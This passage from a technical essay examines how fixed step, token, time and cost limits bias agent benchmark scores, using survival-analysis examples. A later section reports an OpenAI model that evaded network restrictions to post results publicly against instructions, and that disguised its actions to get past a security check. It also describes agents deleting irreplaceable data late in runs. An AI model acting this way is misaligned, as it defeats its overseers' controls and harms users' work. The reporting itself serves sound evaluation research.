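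Gemini's 94% probably overstates how accurate it would be on the full set of questions without a step limit, because the questions it finished within 24 steps were probably easier for it than the ones it didn't finish. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) point out in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* that accuracy among completed answers describes a group that changes with the budget. The 23.5% measures only what Gemini can do in 24 steps.

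Jiang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 2,787 competition mathematics questions from each of ten model configurations, capping each answer at 4,096 tokens. These single answers have the same three possible states as agent runs. The weaker models' failures were mostly wrong answers, while unfinished answers made up a larger share of the stronger models' failures. The most accurate model, Gemma4-31B, was an exception, with short answers that rarely reached the cap. The overall pattern resembles the difference between GPT-5.1 and the Claude models on the chemistry questions. If the pattern is general, a fixed limit will account for a growing share of failures as models improve.

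### When a stopped run counts as censored

A run is censored when observation stops before its outcome is known. Methods for censored runs use the runs that continued to estimate what would have happened in the ones that stopped. This is reasonable only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with how the run was going.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states the requirement for agents as two assumptions. Let *T*\* be the step at which the outcome would be settled and *C* the step at which the harness would stop the run. The evaluator sees whichever comes first.

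1. For a given task, *T*\* and *C* are independent.
2. Given everything that happened in the run up to the stop, the fact that the harness stopped it there says nothing more about whether it would have succeeded.

Stopping runs at a limit fixed in advance, called administrative censoring, satisfies the first assumption because *C* does not depend on how well the run is going. The assumption holds even though capped runs usually differ from finished ones.

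Censoring is informative when a run's stopping is related to its chance of success. A monitor that kills runs because they look hopeless causes informative censoring, and so does treating a run as censored when the agent gave up. An agent that gives up was likely doing worse than the agents still working, so their later successes are poor evidence of what it would have achieved. Limits that vary between tasks are less of a problem. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), for example, gives each task its own censoring time to save money. This is compatible with the first assumption if the choice depends on the task and on earlier runs, not on how the current run is going.

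Raghu and colleagues ran the model Gemma 4 31B on 500 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. They observed an outcome in 163 runs, 145 runs reached the limit, and 192 ended because the harness could not parse the agent's output. They treated only the 145 runs that reached the limit as administratively censored. They excluded the 192 parser failures rather than treating them as neutral technical losses, because a model that produces malformed output is plausibly also failing at the task.

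The exclusion suited their purpose of scoring forecasts, but it would distort a success rate. Parser failures should count as failures when a user would face them too, and the success rate should then be calculated over all 500 runs. Calculating it over only the remaining 308 would make it 1.6 times as high.

The forecasts in question are probabilities, stated at each step, that the task will eventually succeed. For a finished run, the usual logarithmic score of a forecast *F* is log *F* if the task succeeded and log(1 − *F*) if it failed. For a capped run the outcome is missing, so the exact rule of Raghu and colleagues uses

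*q* log *F* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *F*),

where *q* is the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued. Estimating *q* means restarting the run many times from the point where it stopped. When that is too expensive, they set *q* to zero, which amounts to calling every capped run a failure.

Including the 145 capped runs as failures raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, where higher is better. The score rose without any improvement in forecasting, because the agent's forecasts on those runs were fairly low and a low forecast scores well if the run counts as a failure. Raghu and colleagues also prove that with *q* set to zero, the rule rewards forecasts of success *within the limit* instead of eventual success. The size of the increase comes from one model and one harness, but the change in what the score measures does not depend on either.

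### Ten runs and four success rates

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs, each with a limit of 10 million tokens. Four solve the task, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 million tokens. One ends at 4 million when the harness crashes, another ends at 6 million when the agent gives up, and the other four reach the limit without a solution.

The raw success rate is 4/10, or 40%. This counts the crashed run as a failure, although the agent might have gone on to solve the task. Dropping the crashed run gives 4/9, or 44.4%, but ignores the fact that the run used 4 million tokens without solving the task.

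The cumulative incidence estimate uses the crashed run for as long as it lasted. Statisticians developed it for competing risks, where a case can end in more than one way and one ending rules out the others. Here, the two endings are solving the task and failing for good. At each success, the estimate rises by

(share of runs unfinished just before) × (successes at that point / runs still going just before).

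A success or a final failure lowers the unfinished share. A crash only reduces the number of runs still going.

| Tokens | What happens | Runs still going | Unfinished before | Added to success | Unfinished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | Solved | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 × 1/10 = 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 3M | Solved | 9 | 0.900 | 0.900 × 1/9 = 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 4M | Harness crash | 8 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
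| 5M | Solved | 7 | 0.800 | 0.800 × 1/7 = 0.114 | 0.686 |
| 6M | Gave up | 6 | 0.686 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 8M | Solved | 5 | 0.571 | 0.571 × 1/5 = 0.114 | 0.457 |
| 10M | Limit reached | 4 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.457 |

The additions sum to 0.429, so the estimated success rate within 10 million tokens is 42.9%. An estimated 11.4% of runs give up within that limit, and 45.7% are still unfinished. In effect, the estimate divides the crashed run's tenth equally among the seven runs that were still going at 4 million tokens, so each of those counts for 0.114 instead of 0.1.

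The fourth figure comes from treating the run that gave up as censored too. This is what happens if an evaluator feeds the data into a standard Kaplan-Meier estimate and marks every run without a solution as censored. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies together the shares of runs that get past each success without solving the task:

1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5) = 0.451.

The result, 45.1%, is too high because the calculation gives the agent that gave up the same chance of later success as the five still working. The more often an agent gives up, the more this error inflates its result.

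With ten runs, these differences are small compared with random variation. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses Greenwood's formula for the confidence intervals around its survival curves. For these ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of about 17 points for the estimated 45.7% still unfinished. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would fall below 2 points, but the gap between 42.9% and 45.1% would stay the same.

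Benchmarks handle crashes differently. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, scores crashed and timed-out runs as zero and does not repeat them. This measures how often the agent and its harness succeed as a combined system, which may be what a user cares about. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), in which agents build simulations of living tissue, repeats runs that fail because of infrastructure problems. Each repeat starts with an empty workspace and the full budget. Timeouts are not repeated and count as results.

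Repeating crashed runs introduces the same bias as dropping them. Long runs have more time to crash, so the runs that don't crash are disproportionately short. Suppose an agent would solve the task at 1 million tokens in half its runs and reach the 10 million token limit without solving it in the other half. If the harness has a 2% chance of crashing during each million tokens, it crashes in 2% of the runs that would have succeeded and 18% of the others. Repeating every crashed run until one completes without crashing gives a success rate of about 54.5% instead of 50%. The bias is negligible when crashes are rare, and the cumulative incidence estimate avoids it.

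Crashes before the agent starts can also make comparisons unfair, though they don't cause this bias. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), some agents failed to install on certain tasks, while Terminus-2, which needs no installation, was unaffected. Dropping those errors would mean scoring the agents on different sets of tasks.

### Inside the limit and beyond it

When every run has the same limit and none are lost early, the raw success rate is an unbiased estimate of the probability of success within that limit. The cumulative incidence estimate is then identical. Before the limit, runs leave only by succeeding or failing, so the unfinished share just before any event is the number still going divided by *n*, the total number of runs. Each success therefore adds (number still going / *n*) × (1 / number still going) = 1/*n* to the estimate. Survival methods improve on the raw rate only when the evaluator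 loses some runs early or gives them different limits.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) analyzed 84,540 runs in which, at each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a small reward, which ended the run, or waited for a larger one at the end. The study covered eight models and 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the agent's persona, whether it saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before acting. The event studied was claiming early, which is a failure, so a run censored at step 20 was a success. "Censored" means only that the evaluator did not observe the event before the run stopped, and the event can be a success or a failure.

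All runs had the same limit and only 15 were invalid, so the Kaplan-Meier curve at step 20 should nearly equal the raw share of agents that never claimed. (The paper reports that 17.6% did claim, but 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The higher figure may be an average across conditions.) The curve also shows when agents claimed. About 6% did so at the first step, and the risk of claiming dropped after that.

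Bogdanov and colleagues measured what changed that risk by modeling the hazard, the probability that an agent still waiting will claim at a given step. Their model gives each step its own baseline and assumes that each condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every step. For example, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high with a child persona as with an adult one. Some agents saw their peers' choices, so their runs were not independent, and the reported uncertainty may be too small.

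Without a model, no estimator can recover what lies beyond the longest observed run. In the ten-run example, all four capped runs might have succeeded at 11 million tokens, or none might ever have succeeded, and the data up to 10 million would be identical. Those data only place the eventual success rate between the estimate of 42.9% and an upper limit of 88.6%, which adds the 45.7% still unfinished. Narrowing that range requires either longer runs for some of the capped attempts or an assumption about how the success rate continues to grow, such as a straight budget curve.

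These bounds are narrow when few runs reach the limit. In *Morpheus.AI*, only 4 of 225 runs with the larger model reached the four-hour limit, so letting those runs continue could have raised the success rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, about two-thirds of all runs failed by timing out, so the bounds are too wide to be very informative. The bounds also hold only if agents behave as they did under the original limit. Agents in *Morpheus.AI* could check how much time remained, so some may have submitted early because time was short. The logs would record these as ordinary submissions.

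### What a solved task costs

The average number of tokens used in solved runs is a common measure of efficiency, but it understates how many tokens it takes to solve a task. In the example, the average is (2 + 3 + 5 + 8)/4 = 4.5 million tokens. It would have been 2.5 million with a limit of 4 million, and 3.3 million with a limit of 6 million. The average depends on the limit because slow runs that would succeed are counted only if the limit lets them finish.

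It also leaves out everything spent on runs that failed. The ten runs used 68 million tokens for four solutions, or 17 million per solution. Correcting for the crash barely changes this. The area under the curve of unfinished runs, known as the restricted mean, gives the expected use per run:

2 × 1.000 + 1 × 0.900 + 2 × 0.800 + 1 × 0.686 + 2 × 0.571 + 2 × 0.457 = 7.24 million tokens.

Dividing by the success rate of 0.429 gives 16.9 million, the total someone should expect to spend if they keep making fresh attempts with the same limit until one succeeds. This is nearly four times the average for solved runs.

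Comparisons between methods can have the same problem. *Beyond Token Savings* leaves time-capped runs out of its resource comparisons. To see whether shortening the context makes agents work longer, it compares the number of model calls in successful attempts. It includes only tasks that the agent solved in at least two of three attempts both with and without the shortening, and using the same tasks for both removes one source of unfairness. On Terminal-Bench, one shortening method still increased calls by about 180% for a Qwen model and 152% for Devstral. The real slowdown is probably larger, because the average excludes attempts that the method slowed so much that they ran out of time.

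## Comparing fast and slow models under one limit

A shared limit equalizes only the resource it measures, such as time or tokens. Under a 90-minute limit, a fast model may process far more tokens than a slow one, whereas a million-token limit may give the slow model far more time. The choice of unit can therefore determine which model scores higher.

### Steps, tokens, minutes and dollars

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recorded all four quantities for the same runs. Its agents operated a Linux desktop by screenshot, mouse and keyboard on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for computer use. The table gives averages per task for four models whose scores lie within four points (two tasks) of each other. "Low" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. A step here is one request to the desktop, which can contain several clicks or keystrokes.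 The token counts cover only what the model generated.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Steps | Tokens | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 5.9 | 1,579 | 89.5 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 1,564 | 127.1 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 14.0 | 1,795 | 85.9 | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 11.7 | 10,435 | 443.7 | $0.50 |

Astra used the fewest steps, Opus 5 took the least time and Gemini cost the least. Gemini and Astra used nearly the same number of tokens. Kimi K3 cost slightly less than Astra, even though it generated 6.6 times as many tokens and took five times as long.

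A limit on steps favors models that do a lot in each step. Astra and Gemini performed about the same number of individual actions (19 and 20), but Astra took about a third as many steps. The harness also affects how much a model does per step. *OpenGCUA* (2026) compared two ways of running Astra on 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks. When Astra could write short programs with loops and checks instead of lists of clicks, its steps per task fell from 102.1 to 33.5, while its output stayed at about 31,000 tokens. A 50-step limit would have restricted Astra far more when it wrote lists of clicks than when it wrote programs. Evaluators also have to say what they count as a step. On OSWorld, Muse Spark 1.1 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 26 model responses per task, which contained 70 requests to the desktop and 146 individual actions.

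A limit on tokens favors models that reason tersely. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks and found that average use ranged from 3.2 million tokens per task for GPT-5.5 to 29.4 million for GLM. A limit of five million tokens would be ample for an average GPT-5.5 run but would cover only about a sixth of an average GLM run. Terse models aren't always efficient in other ways. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview at two reasoning settings, and it generated 1,598 tokens per task at the low setting and 4,125 at the medium one. But at the low setting it kept repeating actions that had failed, so it took 492 seconds instead of 268, cost $1.40 instead of $0.59, and scored 33.6% instead of 57.6%. A cap on generated tokens would therefore favor the slower, more expensive, and lower-scoring setting.

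A time limit favors models whose providers serve them quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 generates 32.9 tokens per second and GLM-5.2 about 5.4 times as many. In an hour of uninterrupted generation, Kimi K3 would write about 118,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 about 640,000. Speed depends on the model, the provider's hardware and how many other customers the provider has. To compare runs without these speed differences, Aggarwal and colleagues also estimated how long each run would have taken if every model generated 100 tokens per second. Opus 5 finished slightly sooner than Astra in practice, but would have taken longer at the common rate because it generates more tokens.

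A dollar limit favors models with cheaper tokens. In a small test on four Mac tasks, *OpenGCUA* found that Qwen3.8-Max generated 5.7 times as many output tokens as Astra but cost $1.49 per task, compared with $18.29 for Astra. Two runs with similar token totals can also differ several-fold in cost because cached input is much cheaper than uncached input, according to *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026). A harness can therefore make a model more expensive by disrupting the cache. When *OpenGCUA* replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders, the cached share of Qwen3.8-Max's input fell from 75.6% to 68.6%.

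### Two models under five limits

Suppose an evaluator has measured budget curves for two models on the same tasks. With *t* as the number of tokens per run in millions, their success rates are

A(*t*) = 0.45(1 − e^(−*t*/2))

B(*t*) = 0.75(1 − e^(−*t*/10))

Model A's success rate can never exceed 45%, but it reaches 63% of that maximum within 2 million tokens. Model B's maximum is 75%, and it needs 10 million tokens to reach 63% of it. With a limit of 3 million tokens, A leads by 35% to 19%. Their success rates are equal near 9 million tokens, at about 44.5%. At 30 million, B leads by 71% to 45%.

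Suppose also that A's provider processes 1 million tokens an hour and charges $1 per million, while B's processes 4 million an hour and charges $4 per million. An average step takes 20,000 tokens for A and 100,000 for B, because B reads more files at once.

| Limit per run | Tokens for A | Tokens for B | A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million tokens | 3M | 3M | 35% | 19% |
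| 30 million tokens | 30M | 30M | 45% | 71% |
| 3 hours | 3M | 12M | 35% | 52% |
| $12 | 12M | 3M | 45% | 19% |
| 100 steps | 2M | 10M | 28% | 47% |

B leads at every time limit because its fast serving more than makes up for its slow start. With a dollar limit, A leads until the budget reaches about $37 per run.

All five rows are correct. A is the better choice under a limit of 3 million tokens per task, but that row doesn't show that A can solve more of the tasks.

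The slope at the limit helps to spot a score that is still rising, but it gives little warning of a crossing, so finding one requires longer runs. Between 1.5 and 3 million tokens, A gains 11 points and B gains 9, so an evaluator who stopped at 3 million would see A ahead and apparently widening its lead. In the next doubling, A gains 8 points and B gains 14.

### Crossings in measured curves

*OpenGCUA* applied spending caps afterwards to recorded runs on its 82 desktop tasks. A run kept its final partial score if its total cost fit under the cap, and otherwise scored zero. As the cap rose, the leading model changed from Qwen3.8-Flash to GLM-5.3-Flash, then to Gemini 3.8 Flash and finally to GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 60.5 at about $0.38 per task, while Astra scored 75.7 at about $15.26, or 40 times the cost.

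When runs were limited by time instead of money, Astra led at most of the limits. The time results are only exploratory, because the researchers didn't control for rate limits, queues at the providers or the number of tasks running in parallel. The scoring rule also ignores any partial credit a run earned before the cap. This puts expensive models at a disadvantage, so Astra might take the lead at a somewhat lower budget than the results show.

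Extra time doesn't help all models equally. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on scientific tasks that involve finding and running a published specialist model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. It limited minutes instead of steps because a step could be anything from a quick file read to fine-tuning a model. As the limit rose from 5 to 10 to 20 minutes, more runs finished for all three sizes of Qwen3.5 tested, but the average score of the finished runs rose only for the largest size and fell for the other two.

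A longer limit changes which runs are in that average, but the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every limit, so selection probably doesn't fully explain it. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time may mainly let a weaker agent continue an unproductive approach until it submits something. The effect also depends on the model family. Of the settings they varied, the information in the instructions mattered most for the Qwen models and the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5.

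Some benchmarks use several limits for this reason. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science competitions, allows 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick baseline and improving it step by step are different capabilities.

Some rankings are more stable than this. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran models directly and through three agent harnesses on reasoning problems with checkable answers, then re-scored the same attempts under 17 lower time caps. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark where the comparison was possible, the four setups ranked in the same order under every cap that preserved more than 99% of each setup's accuracy. This is a fairly weak test, because a cap that reduces accuracy so little can reorder only setups that were nearly tied.

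A score gap under a time limit can reflect a difference in speed, and the clearest evidence comes from running the same model in two harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. When they extended the time limits up to 32-fold, most of that gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's lead on the standard leaderboard therefore comes mostly from making the model faster rather than more capable.

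Buchanan and colleagues' budget curves also include cases where more time would not let the slower model catch up. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.4 both eventually solved a large share of the tasks, though GLM 5.1 needed a much smaller budget. The smaller open models they tested, such as Qwen 3.5 27B, leveled off at a lower share. They call any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point" and recommend testing how sensitive the results are to it.

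### What a 90-minute limit measured

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has a nominal limit of 90 minutes per task, and Li and colleagues published how much time each of the 17 models used. The table lists six of the models, with the number of tasks on which each reached the 0.95 pass threshold.

| Model | Passed (of 46) | Tokens per task | Steps | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 8.9M | 197 | 74.9 | $10.95 |
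| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.2M | 208 | 72.9 | $21.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 20.2M | 314 | 90.0 | $6.13 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 | 5.0M | 305 | 84.6 | $8.16 |
| Hy3 | 1 | 25.3M | 435 | 176.1 | $3.62 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 16.0M | 331 | 69.5 | $19.64 |

MiniMax M3 used nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 for less than a third of the cost. A limit of 5 million tokens would have left room for GPT-5.5's average run but stopped MiniMax's about a quarter of the way through. A $10 limit would have stopped GPT-5.5's about halfway and left MiniMax's alone. (With cache discounts, the models could rank differently on cost.)

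Li and colleagues write that their rankings partly reflect "time efficiency", meaning how much of the task a model can complete within a fixed time limit. This fits with the large number of failed runs that timed out. But without runs at a longer limit, we can't tell how much of Grok 4.5's lead comes from speed. A short average time doesn't by itself show efficiency either, since Grok 4.20 had the shortest and passed nothing.

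The limit also suits some models better than others because Li and colleagues calibrated the tasks to one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They repeatedly ran it for 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. The difficulty is different for a model that works at a very different pace, or whose provider serves it more slowly.

Two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. GPT-5.3 ran in Codex while the other models ran in Terminus-2, and Buchanan and colleagues showed how much the choice of harness can matter under a time limit. Hy3 ran well past the stated limit and processed 25 million tokens. At its average pace, it would have processed about 13 million in 90 minutes. It still passed only one task, so the extra time probably didn't raise its rank by much.

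### Memory, processors and server load

Agents also have limited memory and processing power, and these limits can change scores in much the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described running the same Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system killed a task's container (the sealed environment in which the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than at the strictest setting.

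Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within noise because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, so the agent was solving tasks it could not solve before.

One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows why. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favors methods that use little memory, while a generous one also lets heavier methods succeed. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks need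 fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This applies most clearly to scores from different organizations. When one evaluator runs two models on the same machines, some of the shift in scores should cancel out, although the Bayesian network task shows why not all of it may. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this formally.

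Faster infrastructure doesn't always make agents faster. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version of their desktop system that cut processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds, because it sometimes received a screenshot before the application had updated and had to request another.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processors and memory for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom, then chose settings that would not affect the final scores. Every task now has an 8-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues had aimed only to give the reference solution and the grader a margin of at least 1.5 times what they needed. This ensures that a correct solution can run, but the reference solution's running time is a poor guide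 to how long an agent needs to find a solution, because the reference is already written.

An 8-hour limit removes most of the advantage of being fast, and so most of the penalty for wasting tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time limit or exceeded its maximum output length. The new version of the benchmark isn't directly comparable with the old one, because the maintainers also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. They now treat any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun every model.

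### Matching the limit to the use

The argument for a fixed limit is that users have to wait for results and pay for tokens. In the OSWorld runs, Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting scored the same as Astra at its high setting, 89.6%, but took 4.4 times as long. Most customers would prefer Astra if the prices were similar, but scores measured under a generous limit wouldn't show the difference in speed. A fixed limit also makes it harder for a developer to raise a model's score by using more compute.

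This is a good argument for a limit close to what users would accept, but not for whichever limit the harness happens to have. Someone waiting at a screen cares mostly about time. A company that processes thousands of support tickets overnight cares more about cost. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has to consider attackers with large budgets. Step limits are easy to enforce, but they are hard to justify as a model of real use because almost nobody pays by the step.

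An evaluator can cover several of these uses with one batch of long runs by re-scoring the runs under smaller limits in any unit the harness logs, much as *AlphaDiana* did with time and *OpenGCUA* did with money. The evaluator can then report which model leads at the budget that matters for the intended use, and the budget at which the lead changes. If users might plausibly choose budgets on either side of that point, a single ranking would mislead some of them.

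Agents given the same cap can use different amounts of it, because they can stop early. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 66 and 70 minutes per task, which suggests they often stopped before time ran out. *OpenGCUA* offers a better basis for comparing costs because it plots scores against each model's average spending, including on failed attempts, instead of against the cap.

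The right measure of time depends on why someone is comparing the models. Measured time is best for a customer choosing between services today, though providers can change their speeds at any point. Assuming the same token rate for every model is better for comparing the models themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate time by adding the recorded time in the environment to the time needed to generate the tokens at 100 per second. This estimate leaves out the time a model takes to read its input, so it probably favors agents that take many short steps.

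## Behaviour that appears only late in a run

Cutting off a run can hide an agent's behaviour as well as lower its score, as with the hypothetical agent that deleted a test only after step 200. This problem is most serious in safety evaluations, which often test whether an agent ever does something rather than how often it succeeds.

### Three ways behavior can depend on length

The simplest explanation is that a longer run gives the agent more chances to do harm. If a harmful action is as likely at step 1 as at step 2,000, a run twenty times as long will contain twenty times as many harmful actions on average.

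The rate per step can also rise during a run, because earlier mistakes stay in the conversation and later steps build on them. Compaction may also drop an instruction the agent was following.

Some actions are possible only after the agent has finished earlier stages. It can't misreport test results before it has run any tests, or misuse a password it has not found yet. Whether it can take such an action depends on how far it has got in the task, and the step count is only a rough guide to that.

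Suppose an evaluator makes 60 runs of 100 steps each and sees no incident. If the chance per step is a constant *p* and steps are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in 6,000 steps is (1 − *p*)^6000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0005, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. (A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean steps.) But a rate of 0.0005 over a run of 2,000 steps gives

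1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 0.63,

or a 63% chance of at least one incident. If the rate isn't constant, the same 60 runs rule out even less.

| How the rate behaves | Highest rate that 60 clean runs allow | Chance of an incident in 2,000 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 0.0005 | 63% |
| Rises in proportion to the step number | 0.001 at step 100, 0.02 at step 2,000 | over 99.9% |
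| Zero until step 500 | no bound | up to 100% |

These are the worst cases that fit the data, not predictions. In the last row, the short runs contain no relevant steps, so doing 6,000 of them instead of 60 would not help.

If the rate is constant, the evaluator needs about 117,000 clean steps to bring the worst case for a 2,000-step run below 5%, which means about 1,170 runs of 100 steps or 59 runs of 2,000. The long runs are better evidence because their result holds whichever row of the table is true. With either run length, the tasks have to resemble those in real use, because only a few kinds of task may provoke the behavior, and clean steps on other tasks would then be no evidence that it is rare.

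### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them publicly. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off outside networks, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the result and used it in their own entries.

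In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again, though it was open with the user about getting around the check. OpenAI notes that individual steps in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

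The public submission depended on the run's length, because an hour of attempts gave the model many more chances than a short run would, and because it couldn't publish a result until it had one. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which could make violations more frequent as a run goes on.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better, after which it stayed aligned through longer runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session, then restored limited access. In replays of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. However, one of those was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission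 to stop if it hadn't timed out, so the rating partly reflects luck.

The account gives no incident rates or run lengths, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from longer runs and how much from a more capable and persistent model. Still, OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match the length of runs in real use.

### How mistakes build up

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,518 ordinary benchmark runs, of which 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 software engineering and 102 biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and every step in the command-line and software engineering runs is also labelled correct or incorrect. AI judges then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and by whether they occurred in the first, middle or last third of the run.

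Tool and setup mistakes, such as assuming a program is installed when it isn't, fell from 14% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to about 3% in the last third. Mistakes in ending the run, such as declaring the task done while work remained, appeared only late and made up about 6% of mistakes in the last third. Mistakes in checking the work also appeared only late and reached about 4%.

Errors also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in command-line tasks. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong. That probably overstates the effect, because hard tasks and weak models produce more errors at every step, and pooling them with easier runs makes errors seem to cause later errors more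 often than they do. Some of the effect does seem to be real, since the share of mistakes that the main judge considered fresh, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last.

Even taken at face value, these figures don't imply that the error rate keeps climbing. Let *a* be the chance of an error after a correct step and *b* the chance after a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before, the share of wrong steps soon settles at

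*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

This gives 4.8% for software engineering and 11.2% for command-line tasks, close to the 4.3% and 10.9% of steps that the annotations mark as wrong. A string of errors would last about two steps on average, and step 2,000 would be no more likely to be wrong than step 20. An error rate that rises over hundreds of steps requires a longer-lasting cause, such as a corrupted file, a lost instruction or a false belief that the agent never rechecks.

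Whether a mistake lasts depends a lot on feedback. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software engineering tasks, where failing tests expose errors, but only 19% of the command-line tasks. Within each kind of task, whether the agent noticed the mistake changed the success rate by at most two percentage points. Late problems are therefore most likely in tasks where nothing in the environment exposes errors.

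In some runs that the benchmarks scored as solved, the agent had done damage. In one, it ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A safety audit by an AI judge found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many happened late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed other resources to keep going.

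Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. The paper's other counts imply about 1,150 solved runs, so this is between 0.3% and 1.2% of them. That is rare per run, but these runs were short. The whole collection contains roughly 75,600 steps, which makes 65 unsafe actions a rate of about 0.0009 per step. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one would be 8% in 100 steps and 82% in 2,000. (It would be lower if the same few runs account for many of the 65.)

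### Late in steps or late in the run

"Late" in this study means the last third of a run. The software engineering runs averaged 28 steps and the command-line runs 33, so the last third of an average-length run began before step 25. Most of these late mistakes would still have occurred within a 100-step limit.

Faults in ending and checking come towards the end of a run, whatever its length, although Rahman and colleagues describe them as ones that "a long run alone produces". An agent can wrongly declare even a ten-step task finished. Truncation at any length hides these faults, because an agent that the harness cuts off never gets to submit. Forgetting an instruction after 1,500 steps, however, depends on the absolute number of steps, so a 100-step run cannot reproduce it.

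An older experiment shows how far the two measures can differ. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business for up to 2,000 messages and recorded when each model stopped making sales.

| Model | Simulated days until sales stopped | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 44% |
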